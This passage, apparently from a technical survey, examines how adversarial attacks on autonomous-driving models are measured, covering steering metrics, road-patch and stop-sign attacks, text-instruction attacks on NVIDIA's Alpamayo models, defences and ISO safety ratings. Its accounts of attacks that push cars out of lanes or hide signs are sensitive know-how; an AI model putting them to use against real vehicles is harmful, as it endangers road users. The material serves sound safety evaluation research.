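The attack also changes acceleration, which the paper reports separately as an average speed difference of 22.3 km/h for the same CARLA model. The two effects can make each other worse. If a car at 36 km/h sped up by that amount, a given steering error would move it about 2.6 times as far sideways in the same time. Neither average includes this interaction, and because the researchers used recordings, no car responded to the changed outputs.

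### Five attacks with the same average

Even a signed average omits the order of the changes. Suppose the example car drives at 10 m/s, with ten frames per second and no correction. We compare five attacks that each change the front-wheel angle for two seconds. The average size of the change is 1° for each attack.

| Change in steering | Signed average | Largest change | Frames above 1.5° | Sideways displacement after 2 s |
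|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° right throughout | 1° | 1° | 0% | 1.29 m |
| 2° right in the first second, then none | 1° | 2° | 50% | 1.94 m |
| None in the first second, then 2° right | 1° | 2° | 50% | 0.65 m |
| 1° right for a second, then 1° left | 0° | 1° | 0% | 0.65 m |
| 1° right and left in alternate frames | 0° | 1° | 0% | 0.06 m |

An early error moves the car three times as far as the same error a second later, because the car travels on the wrong heading for longer. The first attack in the table never exceeds the 1.5° threshold, but it moves the car well over a highway lane line. The last two attacks score the same on every steering measure in the table, but their displacements differ by a factor of ten.

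### Summed steering and path deviation

Boloor, He and colleagues ran into this problem in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), where they tested whether black lines painted on the road could make a simulated car crash. Unlike the studies above, theirs let the model drive. They looked for lines that maximised or minimised the sum of the steering angles while the lines were in view. They argued that a large enough sum would certainly make the car veer off the road if its acceleration stayed the same.

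The follow-up paper *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) compared that sum with two other quantities. In the formulas, θ is the steering angle in each frame, p is the car's position, and "base" marks a drive without painted lines.

$$\text{summed steering} = \sum_i \theta_i \qquad\qquad \text{absolute difference} = \sum_i |\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{base}}|$$

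$$\text{path deviation} = \sqrt{\sum_i \lVert p_i-p_i^{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

On a straight road and in a left turn, summed steering was very similar for a normal drive, a failed attack and a successful attack, even though the successful attack clearly took the car off its path. On the straight road, the model steered back after the car strayed, which cancelled much of the earlier steering. In the left turn, the attack also changed the throttle, so the car sped up and got further along its route.

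The first case follows from the bicycle model, in which the sum of the steering angles at a constant speed is proportional to the total change in the car's heading. A car that swerves into the next lane and straightens up has the same heading as before, so its summed steering is zero, just as if it had stayed in its lane. Path deviation distinguishes the two because it uses the car's position.

The researchers then used each quantity as the target of an automated search for harmful lines. The table shows the number of simulated runs, out of 600, in which the car left its lane.

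| Quantity the search maximised | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering | 81.8% | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| Path deviation | 35.4% | 76.2% | 42.8% |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% |

Path deviation did better than summed steering on the straight road and in the right turn, but much worse in the left turn. The absolute steering difference did best everywhere. However, this experiment tests how well each quantity guides a search, not how well it describes the result of a given attack. Once the car has strayed, the absolute difference also counts the steering that brings it back, so a good recovery raises the score.

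Path deviation has weaknesses too. It compares positions at the same moment, so a car that stays in the middle of its lane but drives faster can have a large deviation. This may be why it did badly as a target in the left turn. Path deviation also grows with the length of the test, so a car that stays one metre from its normal path scores 5 after 25 frames and 10 after 100. The largest sideways distance from the lane centre, in metres, would avoid both problems.

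The definition of success also depends on what the attacker wants. In another experiment, Boloor and colleagues tried to make the car take a different turn at a junction without causing a collision or other infraction, so they counted a crash as a failed attack. They succeeded in 14.8% of attempts to turn the car right when it should have gone straight, and the other 85.2% could include crashes.

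### Errors that last

A more recent measure checks how long an error lasts. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, attacked NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which plan a trajectory and describe their reasoning in words. They start with the excess error,

$$e = d(\text{attacked},\text{reference}) - d(\text{normal},\text{reference})$$

where d is a distance in metres and the reference is the recorded path. An attack therefore gets no credit for errors the model would have made anyway. When the model drives in simulation, the attack succeeds only if the average excess stays above a threshold over some unbroken series of steps of a minimum length. A single bad moment is not enough, and a long stretch of good driving cannot hide a serious deviation. The same idea would work for a steering regressor, with the car's sideways deviation as the distance.

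For one of the models, the success rate was 33.6% on recordings and 72% in simulation. These rates are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in more than whether the car was being driven. On recordings, the researchers tried many alterations of each input and counted a success if any of them worked. In simulation, they used one random alteration per step and counted a success if the car strayed for long enough at any point in the drive. The simulated drives also vary by chance, and subtracting one normal drive does not remove that variation. Teymoorianfard and colleagues could compare pairs of normal drives in the same way to find out how often chance alone produces a "success".

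Other recent work uses both kinds of measure. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scores attacks on trajectory models by average and final displacement error, which have the same limits as in ordinary testing. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses the squared distance from a target steering angle to design an attack, but judges the attack by having the attacked model drive in CARLA. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collisions and road departures. According to *AD²* (2026), such driving tests are still uncommon, and most earlier work attacked parts of a driving system in isolation.

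### What each measure captures

In this table, "road geometry" means the shape of the road and the room the car has before it crosses a line.

| Measure | Size | Direction | Duration | Speed | Road geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of class | only whether it crosses a boundary | left or right | no | no | no |
| Growth of MSE | relative to the original error | no | no | no | no |
| Share of frames above a threshold | only whether it exceeds the threshold | only if signed | number of frames, not their order | only if the threshold depends on it | no |
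| Average absolute change | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Largest change | in one frame | only if signed | no | no | no |
| Signed average change | yes, but opposite changes cancel | yes | no | no | no |
| Summed steering | yes, but opposite angles cancel | yes | partly, as it grows with each frame | no | no |
| Summed absolute difference | yes | no | partly, as it grows with each frame | no | no |
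| Path deviation | as a distance | no | yes | yes | shape of the path, but not lane width |
| Excess deviation over several steps | as a distance | no | yes | yes, if the model drives | only if the threshold reflects the lane margin |

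## When does an attack on the model endanger the vehicle?

An attack endangers a vehicle only if the model's wrong output gets through the rest of the driving software and changes how the car moves. Most researchers have not tested this step. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 on attacks and defences for driving systems. Some papers cover several components, so the survey counts 63 works, of which 74.6% measured effects only on the component itself. Only 7.4% of the works on camera-based object detection, the most popular target, tested a whole driving system, while every attack study in drone security tested the whole drone system.

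The share of studies that measure only an attack's effect on the component is probably higher across all research on such attacks, because the survey left out papers that altered digital images without showing that an attacker could do the same on a road. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues looked for studies that manipulate the car's surroundings and judge the result by whether the vehicle fails. They selected 21 papers from 9,748 search results, but this is not a full count because they excluded most of the other papers based on where they were published.

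### A hidden stop sign can still stop the car

Shen and colleagues built PASS to make whole-system tests easier. The platform connects driving software to a simulator. Researchers can swap the detector, the planner or the entire driving system, add an attack, and measure both the detector's errors and driving results such as collisions. Real vehicles are used mainly to check and improve the simulation.

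The team used PASS to test three published attacks that put a pattern on a stop sign so that the camera's detector misses it. The simulated car approached at 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h), with ten runs per setting. The strongest attack hid the sign in more than 90% of frames captured within 10 metres of it, but the car ran the sign only at 10 mph. The other two attacks never caused the car to run the sign.

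The main reason is the tracker, software that links detections from one frame to the next. In this system, the tracker registered a sign after four frames and deleted it only after the sign had gone undetected for 40 frames in a row, or two seconds. The attacks worked best close to the sign, by which point the tracker had usually registered it.

Suppose the tracker has registered the sign and the car brakes at 3.4 m/s², as in the study. The car will then miss its braking point only if the detector misses the sign for the entire two seconds before that point.

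| Speed | Distance covered in 2 s | Braking distance | Where every frame must miss the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 8.9 m | 2.9 m | from 12 m to 3 m away |
| 20 mph | 17.9 m | 11.8 m | from 30 m to 12 m away |
| 30 mph | 26.8 m | 26.4 m | from 53 m to 26 m away |

At 10 mph, most of this stretch is within the 10 metres where the attack was strongest, but at 30 mph nearly all of it is more than 30 metres away.

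Forty misses in a row are also much harder to achieve than a high average miss rate. If the model independently had a 90% chance of missing the sign in each frame, it would miss the sign in every frame of a given run of 40 only 1.5% of the time. At 98%, it would do so 45% of the time.

Even an attack that succeeds on many consecutive frames may not cause a violation. Shen and colleagues recorded each attack's best success rate over any 50 consecutive frames. At 10 mph, this rate was 100% for all three attacks, but two of them caused no violations. The rate doesn't show how far the vehicle was from the sign during those 50 frames, and a detector may miss any distant sign, attacked or not.

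When the driving system also received the sign's position from a detailed map, the car stopped even at 10 mph.

The researchers checked the simulator against 20 real approaches to a printed sign. The detector's confidence in the simulation and on the road had an average correlation of 0.75. This is evidence that the simulated images were realistic enough for the detector, but the check did not include a real car stopping by itself.

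### How much of the success rate comes from the attack?

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) also found no violations in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They filmed printed signs at a real roadside from 45 metres to 4 metres away and measured how often the detector recognised them in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car then approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph while the software randomly dropped detections to match those rates. In five combinations of attack and detector, the car never crossed the stop line, although the most successful attack succeeded 71% of the time on average.

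That 71% greatly overstates the attack's effect. The detector in question, YOLOv2, often misses distant signs even if nobody has altered them.

| Distance | Unaltered sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 42% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10% |
| 10–15 m | 29% | 24% |
| 15–20 m | 69% | 65% |
| 20–45 m (five ranges) | 100% | 100% |

The unaltered sign has an "attack success rate" of 66% when averaged over the nine ranges in the same way. The attack therefore added only about 5 percentage points, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

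The absence of violations is also limited evidence. With ten runs at each speed, zero violations is compatible with a true rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The software also decided separately for each frame whether to drop the detection. On a real road, neighbouring frames show the sign from nearly the same angle in the same light, so misses probably last for more consecutive frames and are more likely to outlast the tracker's memory.

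The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. The main tests assumed that the car could stop from 35 mph in about 20 metres, which takes hard braking at about 6 m/s². With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 20% to 50% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the tracker's settings. In tests of an existing attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average.

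Wang and colleagues then redesigned the stop-sign attacks to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For the detector YOLOv5, the redesigned sign had a component-level success rate of 62%, up from 41%. The car failed to stop at this sign in 0% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph.

Here the attack was more dangerous at higher speeds, whereas in Shen and colleagues' tests theirs worked only at the lowest speed. These results are consistent because the two attacks were most effective at different distances. Shen and colleagues' attack worked best close to the sign, where only a slow car still has time to decide whether to brake. The redesigned sign was hidden in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 metres but in only 4% between 10 and 15 metres. A car at 35 mph has to start braking before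 it gets that close, but a car at 25 mph can still detect the sign in time.

### Lane centring fails much more easily

By contrast, the road-patch attack of Sato and colleagues steered the car out of its lane in nearly every test. They used 40 clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to push the car both left and right in each, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. With the least visible patch, openpilot left its lane in 78 scenarios (97.5%), and with two versions that were easier to see, it did so in all 80. The car took about 0.9 seconds on average to leave its lane.

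This is close to the fastest that openpilot's limit on steering speed allows. At 45 mph, the example car would need about 0.7 seconds to reach the local-road line and 1.0 second to reach the highway line at that limit. The patch must therefore have misled the lane detector almost continuously.

A comparison with a simpler attack confirms that persistence matters. The simpler attack optimised the patch for many views of a single frame but did not account for how the car's own movement would change later frames. With a patch 12 metres long, it never succeeded, while the full attack succeeded in 66% of scenarios. At 36 metres, the rates were 50% and 100%.

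The researchers tested these 80 scenarios on recorded images, not in a moving car. They added the patch to the images, calculated the car's path with the bicycle model, and adjusted the images to match. They measured how far this path departed from the one without the attack, and so assumed that the car would otherwise have been in the middle of its lane. Three further tests each covered a different part of the sequence from patch to collision.

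| Test | How the attack entered the system | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenarios | patch added to recorded images | calculated car | left its lane in 97.5% to 100% |
| Model road at 1:12 scale | printed patch in front of openpilot's camera | nothing | camera system requested 24.5° of steering; the prediction was 23.4° |
| Driving simulator | patch in the simulated scene | simulated car | hit a barrier or lorry from all 18 starting positions |
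| Toyota Camry | false lane detections recorded in the simulator | real car | hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 trials |

In the trials with the Camry, openpilot steered at 28 mph (45 km/h) on a dead-end road, with boxes just outside the lane. Without the attack, the car missed the boxes in all ten trials. Replaying recorded lane detections showed that wrong lane positions can make a real car leave its lane and hit something, but the Camry never drove over a patch. The recording also continued regardless of where the car went, whereas a detector processing live images might have recovered as the view changed.

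The Camry's other safety systems didn't prevent the collisions. Lane departure warning relied on the same false lane detections and gave no alert. Forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, too late for most drivers to react. Automatic emergency braking never activated. The researchers suggest that Toyota set it to brake only when a collision is almost certain. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so the system might have braked for a real car.

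### Why the outcomes differ

A stop sign stays in the same place, so a few early detections are enough for the car to stop if the tracker keeps them. An attacker therefore has to hide the sign for most of the approach. Lane centring needs constant position updates because an old position becomes useless as the car moves, so about a second of wrong detections can be enough to push the car out of the lane.

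Memory can also prolong a mistake. The tracker that kept a real sign for two seconds would need only four wrong frames to keep a false one just as long. Limits on steering speed have a similar drawback, because they also slow the correction.

Adding sensors or maps helps only if they don't fail for the same reason as the camera. The PASS tests used a map that was independent of the camera, unlike the Camry's lane departure warning. A map of the lane lines could reveal a false detection, but Sato and colleagues point out that ordinary errors in the car's estimated position would also cause mismatches between the map and the detected lines. A system that reacted to every mismatch would produce false alarms.

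Whether a driver can prevent the harm depends on how soon they notice the problem. In a survey of 100 people, Sato and colleagues found that fewer than 25% would have taken over before the patch took effect, even when the patch was most visible. Once the car starts to drift, it reaches the line before an average driver can react. A driver approaching a visible stop sign has a chance to notice that the car isn't slowing, but the two stop-sign studies did not include a driver.

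### Lane deviation and driving score can disagree

*AD²* reports tests of two complete driving models, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a 1.1-kilometre route with heavy traffic in CARLA. The attacks blurred the camera images, added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, or inserted false objects. The models' other sensors continued to work normally. These are some of the results for TransFuser:

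| Disturbance | Driving score | Average distance from lane centre | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.23 m | completed the route without a violation |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 0.22 m | two collisions |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18 | 0.13 m | three collisions |
| Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 m | 11 collisions, ran three red lights |
| Strong interference in every frame | 0.26 | 1.04 m | got stuck after about 3 m |

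With blur in every fourth frame, the car had three collisions but stayed closer to the lane centre than it did without an attack. Lateral deviation alone would not have revealed the danger. The driving score can also hide differences, since it was close to zero both for the car that had 11 collisions and for the one that got stuck without hitting another road user.

Individual results in this study are uncertain because the researchers appear to have tested each setting only once. False objects in every frame lowered TransFuser's score to 23, but the same attack in every fourth frame lowered it to 1. InterFuser scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 in some drives with an attack. The clearest finding is that both models failed under continuous blur. TransFuser got stuck after 65% of the route and InterFuser after 9%, with an average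 deviation of 5.1 metres.

### When the car already drives badly

Teymoorianfard and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's Alpamayo models in simulation by adding spelling and capitalisation errors to the text instructions. The attack met the study's criterion for a lasting deviation in 72% of 50 scenes with Alpamayo 1 and in 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. Few of these deviations led to harm. With Alpamayo 1, they added only three or four collisions, or about one for every ten successful attacks.

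The effect also differed between types of incident. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack, and under some attacks it did so less often. This doesn't mean the attacks made driving safer, because almost any change may redirect a car that is already heading off the road. Comparing only the totals could hide new failures, since they can cancel out the ones that disappeared.

In six scenes in which Alpamayo 1 left the road, its average extra deviation just beforehand was only 3 centimetres, and none of the six met the criterion for a trajectory attack at that point. The "attack success rate" and the incident rate therefore partly describe different scenes. There were too few incidents, though, to establish which kinds of deviation are most dangerous.

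### Do defences keep the car in its lane?

A defence should reduce dangerous movement under attack without making normal driving worse. Sato and colleagues tested five methods that alter the camera image before it reaches the lane detector, for example by compressing it or adding noise. Strong settings reduced the attack's success rate, but they made openpilot leave its lane in normal driving. With settings mild enough to avoid this, the attack still succeeded in at least 99% of scenarios.

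Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, changed the software that uses the lane detections. When openpilot's confidence in the lane lines drops, their system switches to a second network that estimates how uncertain each line is. The planner then uses recent high-confidence detections to choose a more cautious path, and the car adapts its speed. On recordings and in simulation, this reduced lateral deviation under the road-patch attack by 55% to 90% compared with the original openpilot.

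Whether such a reduction is enough depends on the original deviation and the lane margin. If an attack would move the car one metre sideways, a 55% reduction leaves a deviation of 0.45 metres, which keeps a centred Toyota RAV4 inside a highway lane but not a local-road lane. A 90% reduction leaves 0.10 metres, which keeps the car inside either lane. Part of the improvement may also come from driving more slowly, which reduces the drift from any given steering error. Slowing down is a legitimate defence, but researchers would have to compare both versions at the same speed to find out how much the new path helps.

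Other defences lack evidence from driving. The detector proposed in *AD²* correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks it had trained on. The researchers did not connect it to a car's controls and left the response to an alarm, such as parking safely, to future work. Teymoorianfard and colleagues roughly halved the success rate of attacks on the model's reasoning by correcting the text instructions before the model received them. They tested this on recorded scenes, so the result does not show how many collisions the correction would prevent.

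### What a system-level report should contain

A reader can judge the danger of an attack only if the report describes the vehicle and the conditions as well as the attack. It should include:

- **A physical definition of failure.** Researchers should choose it before the test, for example a wheel crossing the lane line within 2.5 seconds. If they use a threshold, they should explain why exceeding it is dangerous.
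- **The complete driving system.** This covers the sensors, the software version, the tracker's settings, and the limits on steering and braking. Wang and colleagues' results changed from no violations to as many as 50% when only the braking and tracker settings changed.
- **Speeds and scenes.** The report should give results for each speed separately, because the same attack can fail at 25 mph and always succeed at 35 mph.
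- **Normal drives for comparison.** The car should drive the same scenes several times without the attack. A test with a harmless patch or an unaltered sign shows how much of the measured effect comes from the attack.
- **Separate counts of each type of incident.** Collisions, lane departures and getting stuck should not appear only as one combined score. For lane keeping, the largest lateral deviation and the time taken to reach the line are more useful than the average deviation.
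- **The model's errors in the same drives.** With times and positions, these show which errors led to a dangerous movement and which did not.
- **The role of the driver.** The report should state whether a driver could intervene, how long they had, and what warnings they received.
- **The parts that were not real.** A simulated car, a patch added to images and a replay of false detections each leave a different link untested.

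The number of drives also matters. Suppose a car leaves its lane in 10% of normal drives and 20% of attacked ones. In 50 drives of each kind, it would typically leave its lane in five normal drives and ten attacked ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 200 drives of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same scenes for both can reduce that number, unless randomness in the simulator makes repeated drives of one scene differ too much.

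## How do safety engineers decide that a deviation is hazardous?

Some lane departures are more dangerous than others, even though a wheel crossing the lane line is a clear definition of failure. Car makers grade the danger using ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. They first grade what the whole car might do in a particular driving situation, then trace that behavior back to the parts that could cause it.

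### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each hazardous event three class numbers, for how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it would be dangerous, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no injuries | incredible | controllable in general, only distracting |
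| 1 | light to moderate injuries | very low probability | more than 99% of average drivers can control it |
| 2 | severe injuries, survival probable | low probability | more than 85% can control it |
| 3 | survival uncertain, or death | medium probability | average drivers usually cannot, or can barely, control it |
| 4 | – | high probability | – |

The percentages come from *Conducting subject studies for the DIN working group Steer-by-Wire* (2022), a report on driver experiments by fka, an engineering company in Aachen.

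Exposure measures how common a driving situation is, regardless of how often the steering fails in it. Driving on a motorway at 110 km/h is in class E4 because it makes up more than 10% of operating time. A steering model's error rate therefore does not affect the exposure rating.

The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development and testing must be. The levels in the official table correspond to the sum of the class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. If the sum is lower, or any class is 0, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

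### Unintended steering at low and at motorway speed

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied this method to a generic lane-centring system in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. They listed 24 functions of the system and considered how each could go wrong. For example, the steering correction could be missing, too large, too small, intermittent, in the wrong direction, unnecessary or stuck at one value. Unlike MSE, these categories distinguish errors by direction and duration.

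Of the 153 malfunctions they found, 113 could lead to at least one of five hazards. In the two hazards closest to a steering model's errors, the system either actively steers the car out of its lane or steers too little to keep it there.

The team then rated each hazard in 48 driving situations. These are some of the ratings for a system that steers the car out of its lane, from the appendices that NHTSA published as a separate volume:

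| Situation | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate, 100–130 km/h | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Interstate, above 130 km/h | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Local road with pedestrians, up to 40 km/h | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Undivided highway, up to 40 km/h | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | A |
| Divided highway, up to 40 km/h | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |

The first and last rows describe the same fault, but severity and controllability are both two classes higher in the first. The bicycle model helps explain why controllability changes. With a constant error of 2° at the steering wheel, the example car from the earlier sections reaches a highway lane line in 3.7 seconds at 40 km/h and in 1.4 seconds at 110 km/h.

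The level drops from D to C above 130 km/h because Americans seldom drive that fast, although a crash would be at least as bad. The level therefore reflects how much safety effort is justified for the whole fleet rather than the danger of a single drive.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to use the worst rating for each hazard, so steering out of the lane gets ASIL D at every level of automation. A few of the low-speed ratings look like mistakes. For example, on one type of road, the team rated the severity of hitting a pedestrian as S1 when the car steers out of the lane but S3 when it steers too little. This does not affect the ASIL D rating, which comes from faster roads.

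Steering too little is rated ASIL B if an attentive driver is supervising, and ASIL D if the driver is not paying attention or the system is designed to drive without constant supervision. The network's output and the road can be identical in both cases.

A limit on how hard and how fast a system can steer can also change the rating. Becker and colleagues assumed no such limit when they rated unintended steering. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system with a limiter. The limiter has to meet ASIL D because nobody can control extreme steering, even with both hands on the wheel, but it is comparatively easy to verify because it needs no camera or neural network. Werling and colleagues put steering within the limits in class C1 because the driver can probably handle it, and they say this class usually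 leads to QM.

At motorway speed, however, C1, S3 and E4 add up to 8, or ASIL B, the rating Becker and colleagues gave to steering too little. To settle such disagreements, engineers need to know what drivers can actually control.

### How drivers cope with sudden steering faults

BMW tested this in traffic near Phoenix, Arizona. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive at about 65 to 70 mph (105 to 113 km/h) with a simulated hands-free Level 2 system, which controls steering and speed while the driver supervises. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the shoulder, first with an urgent warning and later without one.

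The 18 drivers with usable video began steering between 0.42 and 1.44 seconds after the drift started. All of them brought the car back, though several had crossed the line with one wheel. Some steered back so strongly that the safety driver helped steady the car.

Drivers reacted significantly faster with the warning. The warned drift always came first, so drivers had already experienced one drift before the unwarned one, and the experiment may understate how much the warning helped. More importantly, the safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive, so the results don't apply to people looking at a phone.

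fka ran six studies on a test track with cars whose steering wheel has no mechanical link to the front wheels. Experts from car companies had set the strength of each fault so that they expected it to be merely distracting (C0). The participants believed that they were providing data for automated driving. They drove a course marked with cones, and a fault counted as uncontrolled if any driver touched a cone afterwards.

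The experts' judgement held in nine of the 12 combinations of car and fault. In each of two others, one driver left the lane, and the last had too few valid runs. One fault made the front wheels swing from side to side for 2.1 seconds at 80 km/h, in a lane 2.75 metres wide. None of the 28 drivers in a compact car left the lane, but one of the 24 in an SUV did. An alternating error can therefore still take a car out of its lane if the swings are slow enough (0.7 seconds each here) and the lane is narrow.

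The pass criterion, at least 20 valid drivers with no departures, is common in this field but too weak for C0. If only 85% of drivers could control a fault, all 20 would succeed about 4% of the time, so passing is good evidence for C2. But a fault that 2% of drivers cannot control would pass two times in three. A study would need 299 drivers without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that more than 99% can control a fault.

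Cones also show whether a car hit them, not how far it deviated. A driver who is already close to one side can hit a cone after a smaller deviation than a driver in the middle. fka found that the drivers who left their lane had not reacted noticeably worse than the others.

The hazard also depends on how hard the system steers and where the driver's hands are. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* describes tests with 61 drivers at up to 110 km/h. Drivers with at least one hand on the wheel could recover from a sudden false steering torque of up to 1.7 newton-metres, building up at 5 newton-metres per second. Becker and colleagues give 3 newton-metres as an example of a torque limit that lets drivers override the system. The two figures come from different cars, but a surprised driver may still be unable to handle a torque that a prepared driver can override.

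### Is 2.5 seconds a fair limit?

The 2.5-second limit used in attack research comes from a handbook for commercial drivers. Every driver in BMW's experiment reacted faster than that. Drivers who are not watching can take much longer. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which drivers took about ten seconds to return their attention to the road.

The choice of time makes a large difference to how much steering error is tolerable. These are the largest constant errors that keep the example car inside a highway lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h) until the driver starts to steer:

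| Driver | Time until steering | Largest error at the steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest attentive driver in BMW's test | 1.44 s | 2.7° |
| Average in the handbook | 2.5 s | 0.87° |
| Driver who is looking away | 10 s | 0.05° |

Even these limits are slightly generous, because a drifting car keeps moving sideways after the driver begins to steer. With a constant error of 2°, the car is 0.56 metres off centre after 1.44 seconds and moving sideways at 0.77 metres per second. It crosses the line a quarter of a second later unless the driver turns it back first.

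The 2.5-second limit is therefore too strict for attentive drivers and far too lax for distracted ones. The result for the road-patch attack on openpilot still largely holds, because the attack took the car to the lane line in 0.9 seconds on average. Some attentive drivers would have started steering by then, but few could have straightened the car in time.

A warning shortens the delay. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which distracted drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration, and the car crossed the line by at most about one metre. But a warning only helps if the system detects the problem, and the lane departure warning in the Toyota Camry trials failed to detect it.

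Driver inattention may matter more than whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. FAT, the research association of the German car industry, reports that drivers did not take longer to intervene at the system's limits when driving hands-free with Level 2 automation.

### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Crashes are too rare for most experiments, so researchers use surrogate measures, which record how close a drive came to one. The best known is time to collision, the time until impact if neither road user changes speed or direction:

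$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{distance to the obstacle}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* compared supervised automation with ordinary driving. On a German test track, 39 people followed another car at up to 60 km/h for half an hour. Twenty used Tesla's Autopilot and 19 drove the same model themselves. The car ahead then swerved, revealing a stationary target.

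| | Autopilot | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the target | 3 of 20 | 0 of 19 |
| Lowest time to collision under 1 s | about half | none |
| Average of the lowest times | 1.26 s | 3.79 s |

The difference in collisions could be due to chance (p = 0.079), but the difference in time to collision is clear. A surrogate measure such as time to collision has the advantage of giving a value for every drive, even one without a collision.

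The Autopilot group met one of the experiment's three pass criteria, an average above one second, although three of its members hit the target.

Time to collision tracks crashes to some extent in this test, partly because it is zero in a crash by definition. But the result doesn't show how often near misses turn into crashes in ordinary traffic. Researchers would need counts of both on the same roads to estimate that rate, and it might not apply to a new driving system that makes different mistakes.

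The measure also leaves out severity. A car 10 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s and one 30 metres away at 30 m/s are both one second from impact, but the faster car has nine times as much kinetic energy per kilogram.

For lane keeping, the equivalent is the distance to the line divided by the sideways speed. In the example with a constant 2° error, this comes to 0.86 seconds when the car has been drifting for one second. The car reaches the line sooner, in 0.65 seconds, because its sideways speed is still increasing.

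### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers systems that depart from their specification. But a steering network can cause harm while its hardware and software work exactly as designed, for example when low sun hides the lane markings. ISO 21448 covers these cases, which it calls functional insufficiencies, and foreseeable misuse by drivers.

According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 26262 calls for developers to fix every error they find, but no perception system can meet its requirements in every possible situation. ISO 21448 instead calls for developers to reduce the remaining risk until it meets an acceptance criterion. One such criterion is that the system be at least as safe as the one it replaces, and another is that its benefits outweigh any new risks. Developers then turn the criterion into test targets for particular kinds of situation.

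A function can need further analysis under ISO 21448 even if ISO 26262 demands nothing special. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a hands-free system that activates by mistake on an unsuitable road. It rates the fault QM (quality management), meaning that ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, it rates the same event S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, so further analysis is required. The QM rating is questionable, because S2 and C2 lead to QM only if the car is rarely in that situation (exposure E1 or E2).

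Werling and colleagues give one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptance criterion for supervised lane keeping. At 100 km/h, that is one failure per 100,000 kilometres. In 2020, NVIDIA's best PilotNet version drove about 500 kilometres between failures, 1/200 of that distance. In a road test of production cars that year, summarised by USDOT (2020), problems occurred about every 8 miles (13 kilometres), mostly with lane keeping. The three sources define failure differently, but a car that depends on its driver this often is safe only if the driver is paying attention.

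### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a network

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) points out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), does mention them. ISO issued the first edition in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can publish faster than a full standard.

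According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and its ordinary software, while ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the AI system. In a lane-centring system, the lane detection network would fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and the steering limiter under ISO 26262.

The contents of the August 2024 draft from ISO give an idea of what developers have to do for such a network:

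- derive safety requirements for it, including limits on how often its output may be inadequate;
- choose metrics and thresholds, and classify errors by their effect on safety;
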